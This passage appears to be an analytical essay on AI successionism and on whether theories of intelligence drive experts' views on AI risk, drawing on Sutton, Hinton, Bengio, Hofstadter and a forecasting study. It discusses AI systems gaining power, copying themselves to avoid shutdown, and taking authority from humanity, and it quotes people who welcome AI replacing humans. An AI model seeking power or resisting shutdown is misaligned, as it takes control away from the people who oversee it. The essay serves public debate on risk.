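Researchers may well figure out how intelligence works if they have unlimited time. The forecast doesn't depend on that, because companies can train systems whose inner workings they barely understand, as they do now. It also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since slow progress past the human level would be enough.

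The claim about power is the weakest. Humans dominate other animals, but the cleverest people rarely run countries, and rich people hire lawyers cleverer than they are. A machine could likewise manage vast resources for its owners. For AI to succeed humanity, machines would have to gain power for themselves, or people would have to lose the ability to take it back, and Sutton did not argue that either would happen.

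Sutton's theory of intelligence makes the claim about power more plausible. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, instrumental convergence suggests that very intelligent things will tend to acquire resources and power. There is much less reason to expect this if intelligence is only a model of the world, as Jeff Hawkins thinks. But Stuart Russell shares Sutton's definition and is alarmed by the prospect, so accepting the definition doesn't necessarily lead someone to welcome it.

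None of the steps involves reward or learning from experience, so someone who rejects Sutton's account of learning could still accept them all. But they might not find the conclusion inevitable. If each of the last three steps has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of succession is 0.9³, or about 73%.

Patel said that he agreed with all four steps and what they imply. He then kept explaining why he was worried.

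### Sutton's reasons for welcoming it

One of Sutton's reasons is that AIs are like children. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as saying that people guide and teach their children, "but ultimately, they grow into their own beings". Patel replied that parents also try to give their children good values. He added that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody should be comfortable handing power to a generation of Nazis. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, but didn't object to teaching general principles.

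Sutton also asks people to consider "the point of view of the universe". He thinks the universe has produced stars, planets and life, and is now entering an age of design. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have a child without knowing how a brain develops. The makers of a designed mind would understand it and could therefore change it.

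By this standard, today's AI systems are closer to replicators. A company can easily copy a trained network, but its engineers understand little of what happens inside it. If such systems took over, they would not bring about the age of design Sutton wants to celebrate. Even a real age of design might be bad, since an event can be important in the history of the universe without being good.

Another reason is that Sutton thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

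People who agree about every probability can still disagree about succession because they rate the present world differently. Suppose succession has a 50% chance of producing a world worth 8 out of 10 and a 50% chance of producing one worth nothing, so that it is worth 4 on average. Someone who rates the present world at 3 should accept the gamble, and someone who rates it at 6 should refuse.

Steven Byrnes objects that Sutton thinks people must either build superintelligence as fast as possible, even if it may cause extinction, or prevent it forever through a global dictatorship. People could instead try to make sure that the machines will care about them before building any. Byrnes points out that working adults could kill their pets and retired parents and take their things, but don't want to, because they like having them around. If work on making machines care about people raised the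 chance of a good outcome from 50% to 80%, succession would be worth 6.4, and even the person who rates the present at 6 could accept it.

Sutton's distrust of central control also shapes his view. He wrote in an abstract for a talk, *The future of AI*, that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people", and that both need decentralised cooperation instead of control based on fear. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a University of Toronto conference in 2023, called it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones and said that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. Many pessimists share his fear of concentrated power. But if the most intelligent things gain power over time, as he predicts, a few machines could end up with more power than any government has had.

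Sutton welcomes AI succession, but with qualifications. He told Patel that succession could have bad outcomes and that people should try to make the future good. In Toronto he said that some systems, such as self-driving cars, should not have unrestricted autonomy. He has also denied arguing for human extinction. Byrnes, who thinks Sutton is badly wrong about AI, doesn't consider him "omnicidal".

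Sutton's most important condition is that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because if succession is inevitable, it will happen even to people who object. He could reply that succession might come about through many free choices, just as people bought cars one at a time until planners rebuilt cities around them. But the rebuilt cities were still imposed on people who didn't want a car.

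### Other people who would welcome a successor

Hans Moravec, who expected robots to inherit the world, stressed perception and movement. Others who take a similar view have different theories again.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist and neural network pioneer, thinks intelligent machines should learn how to learn. In an essay for Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he writes that as a boy he wanted to build an AI that would become much smarter than he was, and that his 1987 thesis described programs that improve their own learning algorithms. He values complexity, and says people are "not going to stay the crown of creation" but can see beauty in the universe's next step towards higher complexity, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said people should be "delighted"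 to be part of the process.

Schmidhuber does not expect AIs to exterminate people. In organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that they will move into space, where almost all the matter and energy is. He told the consulting firm BCG that superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in each other, and compared this to people's lack of interest in ants. This is not very reassuring, because builders pour concrete over ants' nests without ill will, and an AI civilisation would need some of Earth's resources to reach any others.

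Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to develop technology as fast as possible. He starts from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Verdon describes life as matter that rearranges itself to capture energy, and claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more of it. He wants people to speed up the growth of intelligence because it helps matter capture energy. Sigal Samuel's Vox essay *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes his statement that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

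Verdon comes closer than the others to deriving his values from a scientific theory, but he still needs the premise that people should help along whatever physics favours. The spread of fire through a dry forest is a counterexample, because physics favours it but nobody has a duty to help it spread.

Google co-founder Larry Page is a famous example, though his views are known mainly from other people's accounts. In 2015 he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for opposing the idea that digital minds should take over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page objected to treating a mind as inferior because it is made of silicon. This is a view about which minds matter, and we can infer little from it about what Page thinks intelligence is.

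Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in New York, which Samuel attended for Vox. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. His argument depends more on a theory of consciousness than on a theory of intelligence. If a superintelligence with no experiences killed everyone, the consciousness he wants to preserve would be lost, so he has as much reason as any pessimist to fear that outcome.

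At the same event, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he was fine with humans not surviving, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A theory of intelligence does matter to this argument. Sutton wants future AIs to learn from their own experience, and a successor that learned nothing from human writing would preserve much less of humanity.

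Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sees people and AI as forming a partnership similar to mergers in biological evolution. His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) treats intelligence as prediction and argues that life has become more complex largely through such mergers. For example, the ancestors of human cells absorbed bacteria that became mitochondria, which now supply the cells with energy. At the Toronto conference, where he appeared with Sutton, he said that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is too strong, since humans hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a few centuries of reaching New Zealand.

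A merger could also be very unequal. Mitochondria have survived for more than a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and can't live alone. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism only because they want to become the successors themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres doubts such beings would keep ordinary humans around for long. This worry is reasonable for people who couldn't or didn't want to merge, but it assumes the new beings would not care about them.

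### Minds made of other materials

Many successionists assume substrate independence, the idea that a mind can run on any suitable material, just as a program can run on different kinds of computer. In "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003), Nick Bostrom gave a version in which consciousness doesn't require biological neurons and a computer with the right structure and processes could be conscious.

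This idea implies both that machines can be very capable and that they can be conscious. The evidence for the first claim is strong, because silicon chips now prove theorems and win at chess. The second is much harder to assess, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Sutton's forecast requires only the first claim, while Faggella's hopes require both.

Substrate independence is compatible with successionism but doesn't imply it. People can believe that their neighbours' children are just as conscious as their own and still not want the neighbours to take over their house. Bostrom himself later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the best-known warnings about AI.

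Someone who thinks only living things can be conscious has a good reason to reject the kind of succession that Faggella wants. On that view, machines could run a rich and brilliant civilisation with nobody to enjoy it, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children". The strong form of the embodiment thesis should therefore affect people's views on AI risk, because it implies that a takeover would be worse, though no less likely. It is still compatible with some kinds of successionism. Schmidhuber values complexity, which a machine could have without being conscious, and Sutton's possible successors include augmented humans, who might still be alive in the ordinary sense.

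Many people are unsure whether machines could be conscious. Suppose someone puts the chance at 50%, and values a future run by conscious machines at 10, one run by unconscious machines at 0, and one run by humans at 1.

Hand over now: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Find out first, and hand over only if the machines are conscious: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

Even people who would value conscious machines ten times as highly as humanity should therefore wait, provided that the loss from delay is less than 0.5, that it's possible to find out whether the machines are conscious, and that humans can still refuse at the end. Kulveit argues similarly, without numbers, that because people don't fully understand consciousness or value, replacing humanity could irreversibly destroy things they don't yet understand.

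### Why the idea appeals to people

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he is mainly interested in why it spreads. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Successionism relieves the tension between the two by letting them see themselves as heroes of a cosmic story. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AGI development, and to increase as AGI approaches.

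Kulveit's account might explain some recent converts, but not Moravec, who published his views in 1988, or Schmidhuber, who had his ambitions as a boy, because AGI was then too distant for many people to feel guilty about building it. Kulveit also acknowledges that people can relieve the tension in other ways, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it's better for responsible people to build AGI first. His account therefore doesn't predict who will become a successionist. It also doesn't show that successionists are wrong, since a comforting belief can be true.

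Kulveit's direct objections are stronger. He complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for whatever form is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. Someone who accepts the modest claim could still want humanity to become much wiser before deciding. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would have to use force or trickery. If he is right, succession would not meet Sutton's own condition that it be voluntary.

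In her Vox essay, Samuel answers the appeal to the universe by arguing that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point, because value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks complexity or energy capture is good in itself. It is less effective against Faggella, because things could also have value to conscious machines. Samuel doesn't think it's enough to defend humans exactly as they are, since farming changed human jaws long before anyone could edit genes. She wants a new humanism that can say which changes to accept.

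### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about a milder idea, in which humanity survives but hands important decisions to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls the stronger versions of this idea "handoverism" and says she found it alarmingly common in San Francisco. Someone who builds AI at a big company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying.

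Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the same resignation in an October lecture at Harvard, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said that people in the industry largely expect AI to take increasing control of companies and governments because it seems inevitable, not because they think it would be good. "I despise the silent consensus", he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He argued that anyone who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause much more unemployment than it has. But he accepted that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI start to beat companies run by people.

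*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also collected past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AIs would lead scientific projects and give orders to humans, and raised the possibility of an economy in which AIs distribute resources. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

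Two rival executives had already spoken up for human control, though neither named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

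Most of those remarks were about tasks, so they don't make him a successionist or even a supporter of government by AI. The suggestion that AIs might distribute resources comes closer to government, but he offered it only as a possibility. His distinction between tasks and government is harder to maintain over time. If people handed over medicine, research, finance and defence one task at a time, they might end up handing over most of government without ever voting to do so.

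Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation has some merit, since OpenAI and Anthropic build similar agents by similar methods. For the same reason, different theories of intelligence probably did not cause the quarrel. The executives disagreed about who should have authority, and perhaps disagreed much less than their statements suggested.

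### How common successionism is

Samuel calls successionism "highly influential" and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium. Teslo thinks successionism is not common, even in San Francisco, though both judgments are impressions rather than counts. Faggella seems to agree with Teslo, since he told a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool that probably no other audience in the country would mostly disagree with that view.

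The main expert surveys on AI risk don't measure successionism, and their wording could hide it. Müller and Bostrom, for example, asked about the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. A successionist who felt certain that AI would replace humanity might answer 0% because they wouldn't consider this bad, and someone who thinks AI will never be powerful might give the same answer.

If existential risk includes any permanent loss of human control, a permanent handover to a kind and competent AI also counts as a catastrophe, even if everyone lives in comfort. The AI builder who spoke to Teslo expects something like this and considers it far better than extinction. His estimate of existential risk could be close to 100% or quite low, depending on whether he counts that future as a catastrophe.

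## Changes of mind and other explanations

Geoffrey Hinton, Douglas Hofstadter and Yoshua Bengio all became publicly alarmed about AI in 2023, and all three said that recent systems had overturned something they believed. Their cases are good places to look for evidence that theories of intelligence influence views on risk. But they revised their theories less than their estimates of when machines would overtake people.

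### Why follow one person over time

A roboticist who dismisses AI risk and a philosopher who fears it probably disagree about much more than intelligence. A crude formula shows why it helps to study changes in one person instead:

estimate of risk = *p* + *b* × theory + *c* × circumstances

Here *p* is everything about a person that stays the same, such as temperament and upbringing, *b* is the effect of the theory, and *c* is the effect of circumstances such as the news, a job or friends' opinions. If the roboticist puts the risk at 2% and the philosopher at 12%, *p* could explain the whole gap. If one person goes from 2% to 12% after adopting a new theory, *p* cancels out.

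Comparing people's views before and after a change of mind doesn't control for changes in their circumstances. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, could have changed someone's theory of intelligence and separately convinced them that AGI was close. A person might also become frightened of AI first and then revise their theory to match. People reconstruct their reasons from memory, sometimes years later.

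Researchers may also change both their theory of intelligence and their view of AI risk by coincidence. Suppose that in some year 100 out of 1,000 researchers change their theory, and 100 change their view of risk for unrelated reasons. About 10 will do both by chance. If journalists write only about those 10, the change of theory will seem to have caused the change of view, because readers won't hear about the 90 who changed their theory but not their view of risk.

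### Hinton and the advantage of copies

In the 1970s and 1980s, when most AI researchers were writing rules for computers to follow, Hinton thought that intelligence could emerge from large networks that learn patterns from experience, according to the National Academies' *New Heroes* (2026). He has never given up that theory, but in early 2023 he changed his mind about which hardware suits it best. Until then, he had assumed that artificial networks would improve as they became more like brains. He came to suspect that digital networks might already learn better than brains do, which the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* calls an "unexpected advantage".

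The advantage comes from identical copies sharing what they learn. Suppose three copies of a network train on different documents. The first calculates that a particular weight should rise by 0.03, the second that it should fall by 0.01, and the third that it should rise by 0.04. The copies exchange these numbers, and all three raise the weight by the average, 0.02. If they do this for every weight, they stay identical, and each benefits from documents it never saw. With 10,000 copies, each could learn from 10,000 times as much experience as it had itself.

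Brains can't do this, because one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain. People have to teach each other in words. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explains Hinton's argument and gives the rate of human speech as 39 bits per second. At that rate, sending a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 13,000 years. This exaggerates the difference, since most of those weights contain little new information, but the difference is still enormous.

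Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. He told MIT Technology Review that he had suddenly changed his mind about whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people, according to AP's *Experto advierte sobre riesgos de la inteligencia artificial*.

The argument about copies is a good reason to expect machines to learn more than any person can. It might also raise the conditional risk a little, since a harmful lesson could spread to every copy. But it doesn't imply anything about the machines' goals. For that, Hinton relies on a separate claim, close to the orthogonality thesis. He said at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. He also compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

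By 2023, engineers had already been training copies of the same network on many machines at once for about a decade. Hinton seems to have taken this copying more seriously because GPT-4 and Google's own models had become so capable. Those capabilities would also have alarmed someone who had never thought about copying.

Hinton's fear is older than his argument about copies. In "The Doomsday Invention", a 2015 New Yorker article by Raffi Khatchadourian, he said that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He also said that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, and he said almost exactly the same thing in Toronto 11 years later. So he was already gloomy about the risk if such AI arrived, and the biggest change was in when he expected it.

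His own account is different. According to Shivaune Field, he told the Toronto audience that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good for networks to become more intelligent than people. Perhaps he held both attitudes, and was mostly cheerful as long as the machines seemed far away. Either way, a reader with only the 2026 account would think his view of the conditional risk had changed much more than the 2015 article suggests.

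### What Hinton thinks now

In autumn 2026 Hinton was still worried, and more specific about what to do. In a podcast interview on 6 October, he said people may have only a year or two to prepare, according to *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026) on the Chinese site Huxiu. He wants companies to prove that advanced AI is safe before they release it, as drug makers do, but he doesn't want to stop development. He uses GPT for his own research and compares it to a very clever graduate student. Booth (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton* that in November he said people might turn out to have been better off without AI, and warned of a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems.

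Reports differ widely on how likely Hinton thinks a catastrophe is. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, gives his estimate that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades as 10% to 20%. Hinton said that this was a warning about a serious risk rather than a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The headline of Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, published eight days after that interview, quotes him as saying that he is "not a doomer" and sees a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". The Wikipedia list that Amadori and colleagues reproduce gives 50%. In 2024 Hinton explained part of the discrepancy. He said that his own impression was above 50%, and that he got 10% to 20% by allowing for the opinions of people who disagreed with him. The 1% might refer to a different period or a narrower outcome.

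A researcher who wanted to correlate theories of intelligence with risk estimates could therefore enter Hinton's estimate as 1, 15 or 50. In a sample of a few dozen people, choices like this could easily create or hide a modest correlation.

### Hofstadter and the one-way network

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which traces the self to loops in which a system represents itself. He wanted AI to explain human thought, and programs that merely performed well didn't interest him. He said that the brilliant chess of IBM's Deep Blue revealed nothing about how people play (quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*). In 2022 he argued in The Economist that the neural networks of the time were not conscious (*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*). In one test, he asked GPT-3 when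 the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016.

A year later he described his beliefs as collapsing. In an interview posted in June 2023 and transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He had thought a machine with anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Now part of him thought it was five years away, part thought 20, and part had no idea. He called the prospect terrifying and said he thought about it every day.

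Of the three cases, this one fits the causal story best. Hofstadter named a specific claim about what thought requires, said what had refuted it, and described his fear as a consequence. But the claim may hold up better than he thought. Signals travel one way through a language model as it produces a token, but the model then processes that token along with everything before it to produce the next one. Several people who discussed the transcript online pointed out that this is a kind of loop. Hofstadter could have concluded that thought needs loops and that language models have them. He would then have kept most of his theory and still had to accept that machines were catching up much faster than he expected.

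He was also frightened long before 2023. At a meeting at Google in 2014, he told engineers that EMI, a program that composed music in the style of Chopin, had terrified him. When he played an EMI piece and a real Chopin piece to an audience at a music school, many of the faculty mistook EMI's for the real one. He feared that what he most valued about people would turn out to be easy to imitate.

Hofstadter's fear is only partly of existential catastrophe. He said it was conceivable that AI would destroy humanity but not clear that it would, and he gave no probability. He was more certain that people would be eclipsed, becoming as insignificant beside AI as cockroaches are beside people. He added that it might be all right for AI to succeed humanity over hundreds of years. He had always believed that machines could in principle overtake people, and his new view of intelligence changed how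 soon he thought they would.

### Bengio and the date

Bengio's main hypothesis about intelligence, which he has worked on since 1986, is that a few simple principles, based on learning from experience, explain it. In his August 2023 essay, he wrote that recent decades had provided evidence for this hypothesis.

The essay describes how his view of the risk changed. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and understood the argument that machines might pursue goals people never intended. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and carried on as before. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 was clearly better at reasoning, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing, training and data. He concluded with 90% confidence that human-level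 AI was 5 to 20 years away. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

His theory did change slightly. He had thought that networks lacked an ingredient needed for deliberate reasoning, and he was working on a way to supply it. GPT-4 led him to think the gap was smaller. This changed his view of what a system needs to be intelligent, but it mainly affected his timeline.

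Suppose that in 2021 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and in 2023 a 90% chance. If his conditional risk was 20% throughout, his estimate of the total risk over those 20 years would rise from 2% to 18% without any change in his beliefs about how machines behave.

However, his estimate of conditional risk probably rose too. He had imagined that human-level AI would be quite different from current methods, so it seemed too early to design safety measures for it. Thinking it might be only a few years away led him to read more about safety, and he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. A survey would show his theory of intelligence and his estimate of conditional risk changing together, although the theory never implied the risk.

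### A change of theory without a change of worry

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a useful contrast because he changed his mind about two different things. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that is now MIRI to build superintelligence quickly. He later wrote in "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" (2008) that he had believed a mind much more intelligent than people would discover what was right and do it. Over the next few years he came to think that a mind could be extremely intelligent without caring about people at all, and he became one of the first well-known risk pessimists.

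He was also dismissive of neural networks, and in 2008 he mocked the hope that one would think merely because it resembled a brain. In March 2023 he told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was more intelligent than he had expected this technology to get. He had been wrong about which methods would work, but he was as pessimistic as before.

So his view of the risk changed greatly when he changed his mind about whether intelligence brings good goals, but he was no less worried after changing his mind about how to build intelligence. One would expect this if only the first belief bears on what a powerful machine would do. But this is one man's history, and by 2023 he had been warning about AI for two decades, which would make any change of mind difficult. Yann LeCun saw the same chatbots as Hinton and Bengio and remained unconcerned.

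### Eight weeks of argument

If the disagreement about risk came from a few identifiable beliefs, people who discussed it for long enough should be able to find them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested this for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other experts, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

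The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and holding video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
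|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall in the worried group's estimates. Six people lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was the growing response of governments and the public.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find a system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would become less worried if it didn't. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage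 points to about 21.5.

A single question could hardly have explained much more than 5% of the disagreement, because people can't expect evidence to move their estimates in a particular direction on average. If someone at 25% sees a 20% chance of good news that would lower their estimate to about 6%, then their estimate should rise to about 30% if the news doesn't come, so that the weighted average stays at 25%. Several cruxes together might explain more, but the study suggests that most of the disagreement concerns what happens after 2030.

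Both the sceptics and the worried group thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively. If only AI of that kind could cause the catastrophe, dividing the final risk estimates by those figures gives a conditional risk of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. A theory of intelligence that only made AGI seem distant could not produce this gap.

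The groups disagreed more about how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Theories of intelligence are relevant to the first two questions. Some sceptics also argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to cause severe harm. But the study was not designed to compare theories of intelligence, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement those theories explain.

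The groups were much closer over a longer period, giving medians of 30% and 40% for a wider set of very bad outcomes within 1,000 years, including a halving of the population. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. These are habits of reasoning about history and evidence more than theories of intelligence.

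The study can't show what typical researchers think, because it had 22 participants and the organisers selected them because they disagreed. The sceptics also had a poor record of forecasting AI progress. They came from an earlier tournament in which superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

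### Familiarity, employers and money

Severin Field, who surveyed 111 experts, favoured unfamiliarity with safety research as an explanation for scepticism. That may be right for people who have never encountered the arguments, but the sceptics in the eight-week study read them, discussed them and could summarise them well, and their median estimate barely changed. Bengio understood Russell's case four years before it worried him. Familiarity with the arguments may be necessary for some kinds of alarm but not sufficient.

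The opinions of colleagues also seem to matter. For both groups in the study, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted person who changes their mind has probably learned something, though people may also defer to friends. The changes of mind in 2023 were not fully independent. Bengio cited Hinton's argument about copies, and Hofstadter mentioned hearing Hinton express regret about his life's work. The three scientists' alarm is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached the same conclusion separately.

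Fields and employers also attract people who already hold certain views. This may be why participants at the conferences Müller and Bostrom surveyed were more worried than the most-cited authors. A job can also affect what people say without affecting what they believe. Hinton could speak more freely after he left Google, but he had described himself as pessimistic while he worked there.

Financial interest is an obvious explanation for some optimism. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, said that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. But Constantin notes that in the same interview Huang said AI companies should not release systems they don't control. And Dario Amodei, who stands to gain a lot from selling AI, warns that it could wipe out humanity. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence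 warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, remarks that Anthropic's new investors have been warned.

Cynics answer that such warnings advertise how powerful a product is, or encourage rules that would burden smaller rivals. That may sometimes be true. But if money explains both why Huang plays down the danger and why Amodei emphasises it, we can't use it to predict which position either will take. A more useful test would be whether people's estimates change when they join or leave a company, or gain or lose shares in one.

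### Values and convenient theories

Moral values affect how people respond to a probability more than they affect people's estimates of it. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a podcast, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of something going really badly is unacceptable to him. One of the sceptics in the eight-week study also called 1% a high risk, and another thought the same policies were needed whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. These people could support the same laws even if their estimates differed by a factor of 25. A survey that asks how concerned people are will therefore partly measure their values.

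Values matter more directly to the question of whether machines should succeed people. Hinton and Richard Sutton both expect that people would struggle to stay in charge of much more intelligent machines. Sutton is prepared to welcome such machines as successors, but Hinton, according to Huxiu, denies that greater intelligence gives a system any moral right to replace people. Neither man's position follows from his account of how learning works.

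People may also choose a theory because they like its implications. Bengio suspects he once did something similar. He wrote that researchers want to think of themselves as good, that this draws them to reassuring arguments, and that for years he had been "looking the other way".

Convenience is a weaker explanation for the changes of mind in 2023. Bengio and Hinton accepted conclusions that made their life's work look dangerous, and Hofstadter gave up a belief in the depth of the human mind that he badly wanted to keep. Their new views may still be wrong. Convenience can later favor keeping such views, because a scientist who has become famous for warnings would be embarrassed to withdraw them.

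An experiment could test whether researchers adopt theories of intelligence that suit their views on AI risk. A random half of a group of researchers would read a persuasive account of an AI disaster, and the other half would read a persuasive account of a safe future. Everyone would then say what they think intelligence requires. If those who read about the disaster were more likely than the others to say that machines can't be intelligent without a body, their views on risk would be influencing their theories of intelligence.

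### Why famous names mislead

Much of the apparent evidence for a link comes from lists of well-known people, and such a list can show a strong link even when there is none among researchers as a whole. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers think intelligence needs a body, and that half of each camp are worried about AI, so the two views are unrelated. Suppose also that journalists prefer a neat story, so a researcher has a 20% chance of becoming famous if they think intelligence needs a body and dismiss the risk, or if they think it doesn't and fear the risk. Everyone else has a 4% chance.

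| | All researchers: worried | All researchers: not worried | Famous: worried | Famous: not worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence needs a body | 250 | 250 | 10 | 50 |
| It doesn't | 250 | 250 | 50 | 10 |

Among famous researchers, 17% of those who believe in embodiment are worried, compared with 83% of those who don't. The correlation is 0.67 in this group but zero among researchers as a whole. Real journalists are surely less consistent than this, but they and the organisers of public debates do look for people with strong opinions. They seldom invite researchers who think that intelligence is complicated and the risk is perhaps 5%.

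The labels are also a problem, because writers usually assign them after learning the researchers' views on risk. LeCun, who combines several theories, could count as a believer in prediction or as a moderate believer in embodiment. People who want to show that believing in embodiment leads to calm about AI risk tend to cite Rodney Brooks rather than Hans Moravec. If each of 12 researchers fits two labels about equally well, there are 2¹² (4,096) ways to label them. Some of those will show an impressive pattern by chance, and a writer who already expects that pattern may choose one of them without noticing.

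The same doubt applies to the apparent match between views on general intelligence and attitudes to risk. It is based on fewer than a dozen people, all known partly for their opinions on these subjects.

A fairer comparison would begin with a random sample of researchers who have published on AI, including little-known ones. One set of readers would classify the researchers' theories of intelligence from passages with every mention of risk removed, and another would score their views on risk without seeing the theories. The readers would need to agree on the categories beforehand and allow a researcher to belong to several.
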